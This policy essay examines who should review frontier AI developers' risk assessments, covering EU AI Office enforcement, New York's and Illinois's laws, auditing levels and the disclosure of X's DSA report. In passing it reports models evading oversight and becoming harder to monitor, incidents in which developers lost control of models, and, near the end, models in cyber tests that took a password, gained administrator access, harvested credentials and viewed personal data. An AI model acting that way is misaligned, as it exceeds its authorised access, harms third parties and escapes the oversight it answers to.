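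METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on terms that Anthropic set. Experts whom the Commission appoints would instead work under an official decision that defines their access. The Commission has to consider whether these experts had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

The AI Office can then act on what it finds. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the Act, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. The Commission can also fine developers that breach the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company,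 Alphabet.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach. Otherwise the procedure is slower, since a company facing a possible fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In between, the AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission called these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after August 2026, with formal powers for cases where talking was not enough. The Commission says the dialogues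 were meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much they did because the dialogues are private.

On 24 August, three weeks after receiving its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. An agency is well placed to compare developers in this way, by sending similar questions to the whole industry.

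Each request was titled "Simple request for information", which may have a legal meaning. In EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described a negotiating text that would have introduced the same distinction between simple and binding requests for AI developers. If the August requests worked this way, the AI Office began with its mildest formal instrument.

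The requests that followed in October concerned the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The German news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) says the Commission was seeking information from both companies by 9 October. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. According to a Commission spokesperson's account relayed in Uuk's newsletter, the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

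The agency followed the sequence that advocates of an executive regulator describe. It read what it had, judged it inadequate and demanded more, but it has not reached a remedy. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might open in December or slip to January. On the record, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. More than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed its incident, long enough for a developer to release another model.

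The Commission also faces a dispute about its jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If their doubts are right, the AI Office has strong powers over models on the market but could do little about a model that escapes before release.

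Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they still had an effect, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw the Commission asking detailed questions and publishing preliminary findings. By that standard, the AI Office's first four months look fairly ordinary.

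### Whether officials have the skill and standing

Anthropic's doubts about the expertise of California's proposed Frontier Model Division apply to the AI Office too. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models.

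Five members of the European Parliament had already warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has 140 staff in total, but most of them do other work, so it is further from that target than it appears.

Forty people are still enough to read each Model Report closely, though perhaps not to rerun its tests as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, which would allow four to eight officials for each, before counting other companies. The Commission can also bring in help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from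 the University of Oxford, and a confidential channel through which developers' employees can report violations. Employees who use that channel could save officials a great deal of work by telling them what a Model Report left out.

Expertise also depends partly on access. Officials who receive unredacted assessments from every major developer should learn things that no academic or engineer at a single company can know. If a legislature withholds the files until an agency has expertise, the agency may never gain it. But access helps only if the agency hires people able to learn from the files, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete for many of the same people.

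Standing is a separate problem, as the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model showed in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. It gave a preview version to a small group, mainly American companies, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before a wider release. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that the Commission had asked for access for weeks without success. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had been able to test the model directly, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access.

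There were several possible reasons. The White House opposed wider access on security grounds, so Anthropic may not have been free to agree. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", whereas the UK institute had a record of testing models. The Commission's spokesperson also gave no details of how the Commission would protect such a model, which any developer would reasonably want to know before handing over a powerful hacking tool.

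OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. This helped the Commission, but it also showed how much European officials depended on companies' goodwill. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse cited a Politico report that officials inside the AI Office considered it understaffed and without enough authority within the EU to respond to a major crisis. At a parliamentary hearing, the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, pointed out that Anthropic would come under its jurisdiction from August.

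On 10 September, the Commission announced that Anthropic had given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 and that the agency was testing it. The model had been available to a limited number of approved partners since June, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson attributed the access to "constructive engagement" rather than a formal demand.

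Months of requests had failed, and access came within six weeks of the enforceable powers taking effect. That timing fits the view that such powers change how a company negotiates, but it is weak evidence because Washington's position or Anthropic's own plans may also have changed. The access also went to ENISA, whose job is to protect Europe's computer systems. Giving ENISA access is different from giving the AI Office what it would need to check Anthropic's risk assessment. The powers would be tested more firmly if a developer refused access that the Commission had formally ordered under Article 92.

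### New York's office in a financial regulator

New York has tried to avoid some of these difficulties by placing its new office inside an established supervisor. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services and funds it through charges on large developers. The bill the Legislature passed that June had no such office and would have sent safety protocols and incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The change moved New York away from emergency officials, whom California had chosen months earlier.

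The reasons for choosing a financial regulator are probably practical, although it seems a strange body to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The department supervises banks and insurers, so its examiners already read confidential files, compare companies' risk controls and order changes. It has also taken on unfamiliar technology before, licensing cryptocurrency businesses from 2015 and setting cybersecurity rules for financial companies from 2017. Those rules require companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same period that the RAISE Act allows for AI safety incidents.

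Funding may also have mattered, because the department already charges the companies it supervises for its running costs. New York could extend that arrangement to AI developers without relying on the state budget each year. That should make it harder to underfund the office, though the office will depend financially on the few companies it oversees.

Bank examiners know how to question a company's account of its own risks, which is a large part of the work, but the office will have to hire people who know how to test a frontier model. The office will also have less power than the EU's AI Office. It can make rules and must publish annual reports, but the RAISE Act, unlike EU law, includes no power to demand a model's weights or order its withdrawal, and the Attorney General brings the enforcement cases. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

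## The case for independent boards and auditors

The EU's AI Office and New York's new office can read a developer's file critically, but both are part of the executive branch. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may prefer to keep a worrying assessment quiet, and so may the company that wrote it. Advocates of independent review therefore want the full file to go to people who answer to neither the government nor the company.

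In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for independent private auditors. They say publishing risk assessments isn't enough, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the industry. Private auditors would also prevent one institution from controlling all oversight of AI. Governments would still set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in financial auditing.

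The paper's aviation example shows what can happen when an agency relies on the company it oversees. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39 per cent reported undue pressure from managers. This supports using outside checkers, but it is also a warning about checkers who depend on the company for their income.

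Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations could gain from a law requiring audits.

### Three designs

An independent reader could be a public board with appointed members, a private auditor, or a panel of experts who advise a regulator. Recent laws and bills contain an example of each.

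| | Public board: Senator Warner's bill | Private auditor: Illinois | Expert panel: EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Heads of federal departments and agencies | The developer | The European Commission |
| Who pays | The federal government, since the bill sets no fee for the board | The developer | The EU, not developers |
| What it may read | Threat information, including classified material, but no right to developers' risk assessments | Unredacted material reasonably necessary for the audit | Information it receives through the Commission |
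| Whom it reports to | The bill names no one | The developer, which publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state | The AI Office |

None of these bodies is independent of both companies and governments. The company pays the Illinois auditor, federal officials would choose the first members of Warner's board, and the Commission chooses the EU panel.

Illinois also doesn't license its auditors. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations. Developers would then hire one of these organisations to audit them. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which requires state officials to study whether a similar system would work.

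### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* noted that some industry groups still disputed the audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

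The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor each year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use assessments, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

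This is narrower than a second opinion on the risk, since a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. But the ban on misleading statements gives the auditor a reason to examine the risk assessment too, because it would be hard to tell whether a published summary was misleading without reading the full version and some of the evidence behind it.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't explicitly list internal-use assessments, because developers don't publish them, but an auditor would probably need them to check the summaries that developers send to the state. To protect secrets, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, or make the auditor read documents on its premises. An auditor who found a serious problem could therefore leave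 with little evidence to support the finding if the developer later disputed it.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Brundage and colleagues consider such rules insufficient, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable report. They want the industry to move towards payment arrangements that avoid this dependence. Experiments on auditor pay have tested such arrangements in other fields.

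The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

### Which version Illinois officials receive

Under the Act, neither the Attorney General nor the state agency (the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security) has a right to the full audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both offices. Both can also get access to the report "upon request", but the developer may still make the redactions that the Act permits, so officials might learn nothing new.

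Lawyers who have summarised the Act read it similarly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both describe developers sending the state a redacted copy. DLA Piper adds that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted one.

Section 15 exempts "any unredacted version" of the report held by the agency or the Attorney General from the state's Freedom of Information Act. This would keep a full copy confidential if the state obtained one, perhaps through an investigation or because a developer volunteered it. The section doesn't require a developer to provide one, though it could give that impression.

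Officials would have seen more under an earlier draft. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, would have given them the report on request with only the redactions that federal law required. Eight days later, she replaced it with a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which also let developers redact the report on the usual grounds, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, and delayed the first audits from 2027 to 2028. The replacement added the rules on auditors' competence and financial independence, and the exemption for unredacted reports. The changes probably improved the quality of auditors, but they reduced what the state could learn from them.

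Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply when a developer fails to follow its own framework, so an auditor's account of a material deviation could be strong evidence. But the developer can redact parts of that account before the Attorney General sees it. California's SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full audit report on request.

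The Act offers some protection against excessive redaction. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. But the auditor has no formal say over the redactions and need not endorse the public summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor should attest that the summary is fair, and that arbitrators should settle disputes over redactions. They would send the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Illinois could require the attestation without exposing more confidential information.

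The Act may also influence federal law. Developers can comply by following a federal standard that Illinois has approved, but only if the standard requires independent audits that cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Illinois's own audit clause doesn't mention this assessment directly.

### Senator Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

A public board could keep a company from choosing its own checker. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July 2026, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

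The secretaries of commerce and the Treasury would each select at least one member, as would the heads of NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. The secretary of commerce would also appoint experts from outside government, including some affiliated with AI developers. Congress would not choose any members.

The bill gives members some independence once they are in office. They would elect their own chair and vote on replacements for departing members, so a new administration couldn't fill every vacancy with its own choices. Members could serve two terms of up to three years each. They would have to publicly disclose their financial and employment ties and stay out of decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers.

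The Secretary of Commerce would still have considerable influence. Within 60 days of a member's first appointment, the Secretary would decide whether to restrict that person's access to classified information. Anyone whose access was restricted would lose their seat, as would anyone who failed to get a security clearance. The Secretary could use this power to exclude a real security risk or to remove an expert whose views are inconvenient.

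The board's duties are modest. It would develop a process for testing which AI abilities pose a serious risk, and write best practices on topics like model cards, cybersecurity and the danger from a developer's own staff. The section that creates the board doesn't give it the right to receive risk assessments, question developers or test their models, and doesn't require it to report its findings to Congress. California's proposed Board of Frontier Models would not have received the assessments either, though it would have approved regulations.

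Developers would instead give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A company that didn't could be fined at least $100,000 a day if it failed to correct the violation within seven days. The NSA would share security guidance based on its tests, but developers wouldn't have to follow it. The board is more independent than this intelligence agency, but it would receive neither the model nor the company's assessment of it.

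The board would be reasonably well equipped to receive that assessment. Its members would hold top-secret clearances, and it could meet in private to discuss security weaknesses or companies' commercial information. Congress could add a requirement that developers send the board their files, although the board would also need staff with time to read them.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel advises a regulator that already receives developers' files. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, Article 68 of the AI Act establishes the panel, which advises on systemic risks, methods for testing models and which models deserve the strictest rules. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June.

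Under its own rules, the European Commission must choose the panel's members on objective criteria after a public call for applicants. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts*, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and must declare their interests publicly. These rules are stricter than those for Warner's board, which would reserve places for people affiliated with developers.

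Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel. A member who wants a second term has some reason to avoid upsetting the Commission, but most members will have another job to return to, which makes them harder to pressure than full-time officials.

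The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", the formal warning that can lead the AI Office to evaluate a model. The Commission isn't obliged to act on an alert, but officials would find it harder to claim later that they weren't warned.

Developers don't send their Model Reports to the panel, but its members can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. All members have signed confidentiality declarations, so the AI Office has a basis for showing them sensitive material. But the panel can't easily warn about a danger described only in a file that the AI Office hasn't shared.

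The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Its experts could help officials judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about the summer's hacking incidents. The panel may give this kind of help more often than it raises an alarm.

### How much confidence an audit can give

An audit can range from a few weeks of testing to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

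| Level | Typical length | Access | Estimated cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests on several versions of a model, plus limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
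| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it estimated that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be by mid-year, with some investment. Its estimate for the higher levels, 2027 at the earliest, was much less certain. The costs are also rough estimates.

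Illinois doesn't specify a level. Its auditor could interview staff and examine internal records, as at level 2, or rely mostly on the company's own statements. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but according to the paper, no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is both accepted and sufficiently detailed. Two auditors could therefore reach the same conclusion after doing very different amounts of work.

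The levels also differ in how much of the company the auditor sees. The paper warns that an auditor may examine a well-protected public product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's bioweapons filters, for example, were off for its contractors. A level 1 auditor testing the public product would probably have found the filters working. A level 2 auditor might have noticed the gap, but only by checking the contractors' systems. At level 3, auditors would monitor every system the company uses, including models it never releases.

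Most outside assessments fall well short of this. Brundage and colleagues reviewed current practice and found that most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Developers decided who could test a model before release, usually under confidential contracts, and rarely gave testers more than a few weeks. Some developers didn't name the evaluators they had used. Evaluators focused on what models could do and paid little attention to how companies made decisions or whether their safeguards worked across the whole business.

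Some developers also limited how many questions testers could ask a model, or changed the model during an evaluation, which made earlier results invalid. Companies often refused to promise not to train on the test questions, so a later model might do well because it had already seen them. The paper describes a METR review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report as one of the first level 1 audits, which shows how new the practice is.

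Even a careful audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and safeguards. Under the paper's proposal, certification would lapse when something important changes. Illinois requires only one audit a year, so its auditors may sometimes report on models that developers have already replaced.

### Whether enough auditors exist

Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI developers. Brundage and colleagues describe a few government institutes and a small group of specialist organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Many experts hold shares in the companies they would be auditing. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors, but including them would make the audits less credible.

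The paper proposes a compromise in which lead auditors would hold no shares in the company and other team members would disclose theirs. Recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks in an audit but not lead it. Academics could train as part-time auditors, and large accounting firms could work with specialists. Illinois allows for such partnerships, since an audit firm can qualify partly through experience hiring or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety.

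Money is a smaller problem than the shortage of experienced auditors. If ten frontier developers each pay $1 million a year for a level 2 audit, the total is $10 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of building a single system. But higher fees don't immediately produce more experienced auditors. Illinois left about 18 months between the signing of the Act and the first audits, which may help if firms use the time to train people.

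Government agencies face the same shortage of experts, so it is not a reason to prefer them. Auditors who work for several developers may even use scarce experts more efficiently than if each developer hired its own. But auditors would compete for staff with agencies such as the AI Office, whose safety unit is already small. A country that requires audits could therefore make it harder for its own regulator to hire people who can understand the results.

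Legal risk could further reduce the supply of auditors. A developer might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price, and the damages could far exceed the auditor's fee. Auditors may therefore refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. The paper recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted standards, but warns against rules that would leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm.

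### Whether anyone has to listen

A developer could ignore Warner's board without penalty, because the board would issue only methods and best practices. The EU panel can't order a developer to do anything, and the Illinois auditor can only make recommendations. Independence may make this problem worse, since a body outside the normal chain of command often can't make officials act.

Like AI auditors, financial auditors can't fine their clients, but companies take them seriously because investors and lenders rely on their opinions. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, business customers and government buyers will rely on AI audits in the same way. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would say so and assume the worst. They admit that this pressure may not be enough. Some developers don't focus on selling to businesses, and Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up,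 may not release its models at all, so it may have no customers to put pressure on it.

The paper therefore suggests adding a public body to oversee the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. An equivalent for AI could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. To limit political control, several governments could share the power to appoint and remove its members.

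This would make it riskier for an auditor to approve a bad assessment, but only a regulator or a court could force the developer to fix the problem. In the EU, the panel can alert an office that has the power to restrict a model. In Illinois, the Attorney General can sue, but may have to start with a report from which the developer has removed the most useful passages.

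## The case for publishing the assessments

The Illinois law gives the public a redacted audit report, which mainly covers whether a developer kept its promises. Advocates of publication want the public to see the risk assessment itself, with as few redactions as safety allows. The public would then not have to rely on one recipient being expert, honest and free to speak. A regulator may have no biologist, and an auditor may want its contract renewed, but some readers of a public document will probably have the knowledge and independence to challenge it. A single official also could not suppress a worrying finding once it was published.

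The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters shows how public scrutiny can work. A news outlet picked it out of the long August report, and anyone could then compare it with the February rating.

Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. A regulator with confidential files can make a better-informed comparison, but the public can't check it. Anyone who doubts the Future of Life Institute's grades can read much of the same material and argue for different ones.

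### What each reader needs in order to act

A published report changes a developer's behaviour only if some of its readers can make the developer's life easier or harder.

| Reader | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from a rival or demand contractual protection | A result they can compare quickly, and a rival product that is good enough |
| Investors | Sell their shares, refuse to buy or sue | Reason to think the risk will cost the company money |
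| Researchers | Repeat tests and find errors in the reasoning | Methods, results and access to the model |
| Journalists | Bring a finding to a wide audience | Experts who can explain it, while it is still news |
| Courts | Order a remedy or award damages | A legal duty that the company broke, and someone entitled to sue |

Large customers may have the most immediate influence. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a few customers and distribution channels, and that it courts businesses by stressing safety. A damaging assessment could therefore hurt its sales. Researchers have less influence when a model stays inside the company, because they can criticise the developer's reasoning but can't rerun the tests. Private parties often can't sue either, because a law such as SB 53 lets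 only the Attorney General do so.

### When disclosure laws work

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies for their book *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that publishing information often changes little. For disclosure to work, people have to notice the information, understand it and choose differently because of it. The company then has to notice their choices and be able to respond by reducing the risk.

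Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are one of the successes described in the book. Restaurants had to display a letter grade from their latest inspection where customers could see it. Diners saw the grade just as they were deciding where to eat, understood it without training, and could usually find another restaurant nearby. Owners who lost business knew how to make their kitchens cleaner. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 did much worse. When the level rose from yellow to orange, people learned that the danger had increased, but usually not where it was or what to do about it.

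A frontier risk assessment has more in common with the terrorism alerts. It is long and technical, and developers have no agreed unit for measuring catastrophic risk. Letter grades from an outside panel help with both problems, but most customers would still have little reason to switch developers, because a business that buys a coding tool benefits from a capable model, while the victims of a biological attack could be anyone.

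Disclosure can still work when customers are not the main victims. US factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and the totals they reported fell considerably. Bad publicity and the prospect of stricter rules probably mattered more than lost sales. But the figures measured the weight of the chemicals rather than the harm they could do, so a factory could improve its total without making its neighbours much safer. An AI developer could likewise concentrate on improving whichever test result attracts the most attention.

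Fung, Graham and Weil also think disclosure suits problems where uneven results are acceptable. A city benefits if most of its restaurants become cleaner, even if a few stay dirty. But even if nine frontier AI developers responded to public pressure, a tenth could still cause a catastrophe. Publication is therefore a poor substitute for a regulator who can compel the tenth to act.

The book also describes how disclosure laws can weaken over time. Companies have a strong interest in revealing less, while the people who would benefit from more information are scattered and often unorganised. SB 53 followed this pattern before it became law, when late amendments replaced published internal-use assessments with confidential summaries.

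### X's risk report of 2023

The EU's Digital Services Act is a close precedent, because it makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU publish assessments of their own risks. Each year, these platforms must assess how their services could contribute to harms such as illegal content, disinformation and dangers to children. They send the report to the European Commission when it is complete, and must publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit. Before publishing, they may remove confidential information and details that could endanger security or users.

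The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* describes how the Commission handled the first report from X, formerly Twitter. The Commission received the report on 14 September 2023, and a journalist asked for a copy on 26 September. The Commission refused on 8 November, citing X's commercial interests. In December it opened a formal investigation, based partly on the report. It suspected that X had failed to assess some risks diligently. The public now knew that the Commission doubted X's assessment but could not read it to see why.

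On 20 June 2024 the Commission refused the journalist again, this time adding that disclosure would harm its investigation. In September the journalist complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. X published the report on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed and more than 14 months after the Commission had received it. X had made its own redactions, and the journalist objected that they covered "key parts".

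A year later, on 3 November 2025, the Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the passages X had redacted, and release as much as it could. The Commission refused, and the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), dated 7 May, confirmed a finding of maladministration and closed the case. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to release a document, so the journalist received nothing more.

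The two institutions disagreed first about whether the Commission had to examine the report at all before refusing. The Commission said the report was part of its case file on X, which only the parties could inspect. EU courts let it presume that the files in merger and state-aid cases are confidential, and it argued the same reasoning applied here. The Ombudsman replied that secrecy is central to those procedures, whereas the DSA requires platforms to publish their reports whether or not there is an investigation. X could not reasonably expect the Commission to treat the whole report as confidential when X was required to publish it.

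In its reply to the recommendation, the European Commission also argued that releasing the report early could have deprived X of its right to make the redactions. If X had not answered a request for its views, the Commission said, officials would have had to decide for themselves which passages might endanger users or public security, and X might have sued. The Ombudsman answered that, by this argument, no outside author's document could be released, since any author might fail to reply. The Commission's reluctance is also odd for a supervisor, because officials who can judge whether X assessed its risks properly should be able to judge which passages are too sensitive to publish.

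The Commission feared that disclosure would make platforms less willing to cooperate. The Ombudsman thought this unlikely, because the law obliges platforms to cooperate and the Commission can fine those that don't.

The Commission and the Ombudsman disagreed most about who should check X. The Commission treated the wish to scrutinise X's compliance as a private interest, and argued that its own supervision best protected the public. The Ombudsman pointed out that platforms can enable serious abuses, including sexual violence and violations of children's rights. People need timely information to decide whether to use a platform and whether the rules should change. The Ombudsman has the better argument, because even if the Commission supervises X well, the public can't tell without seeing some of the evidence.

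### Redactions made by the company

The Ombudsman's finding concerned the Commission's refusal to examine the report, not whether X had redacted too much. A proper review might therefore have led to the release of a great deal or nothing.

That uncertainty is a problem whenever a company redacts its own report, because readers can't tell whether it has removed a security weakness or an embarrassing result. Under the DSA, platforms must give reasons for their redactions, and the Commission says it assesses them. But it did not share its assessment of X's redactions, so the Ombudsman could not review it. The Commission later said only that it had not contested the redactions, which could mean that they were fair or that nobody pressed X very hard.

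The journalist argued that the public cannot challenge what a platform removes if the Commission also refuses requests for the original. Frontier developers in California likewise choose the redactions in their published safety frameworks. A law could instead require someone with the full text to approve each redaction by a fixed deadline. In the EU, the AI Office could approve redactions to Model Reports without collecting any more sensitive information, though it would have to accept the responsibility that the Commission declined in X's case.

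### How far the case applies to EU Model Reports

The Ombudsman's best argument depended on the DSA's duty to publish. The EU's Code of Practice requires at most a public summary of a Model Report, so the Commission could argue that a Model Report is closer to a confidential merger file than X's report was. The journalist had a stronger legal case than someone requesting a Model Report would have, but still had to wait for X to publish its report.

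The argument about trust is also weaker for Model Reports. X had to file its report, but the Code is voluntary, so officials have more reason to worry that publication would drive companies away.

Some of the Ombudsman's reasoning still applies. The EU's general law on access to documents covers papers that the Commission receives from companies as well as those it writes. Officials must normally examine a requested document before refusing it, and EU courts have allowed exceptions only for certain categories of document. The public interest may also be greater, because people can't opt out of a catastrophe caused by an AI model the way they can leave X. However, the same law allows refusal on grounds of public security, which would probably cover the most dangerous parts of a Model Report.

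The Commission has since made requests harder. According to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, under rules adopted in December 2024 the Commission presumes that documents from DSA procedures are confidential, although no court had approved this. Anyone requesting such a document must show an overriding public interest in a text they haven't read. Opponents have challenged the rules in the EU's General Court. The presumption, as Privacy International quotes it, covers the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, but not the AI Act. The Commission might still argue that the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, as it did when it applied the reasoning from merger cases to X.

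The same rules limit requests to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in the EU, so an American researcher living in the United States could not ask for an American developer's Model Report. Delay would be a problem even for those who can ask, because if a Model Report took 14 months to become public, the developer would probably have already replaced the model. Fixed publication dates would help more than a right to request reports.

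### What share offerings reveal

Securities law provides another public channel. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus describing the risks to investors. Two frontier developers, Anthropic and xAI (as part of SpaceX), reached the stock market this way in 2026. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that lawyers were also working on a listing for OpenAI.

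Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October, had 93 pages of risk factors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted nearly 70,000 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. It said models were getting better at evading oversight and that their abilities might advance faster than the company could develop and test safety measures.

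Some passages could have appeared in a risk assessment. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed somebody's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

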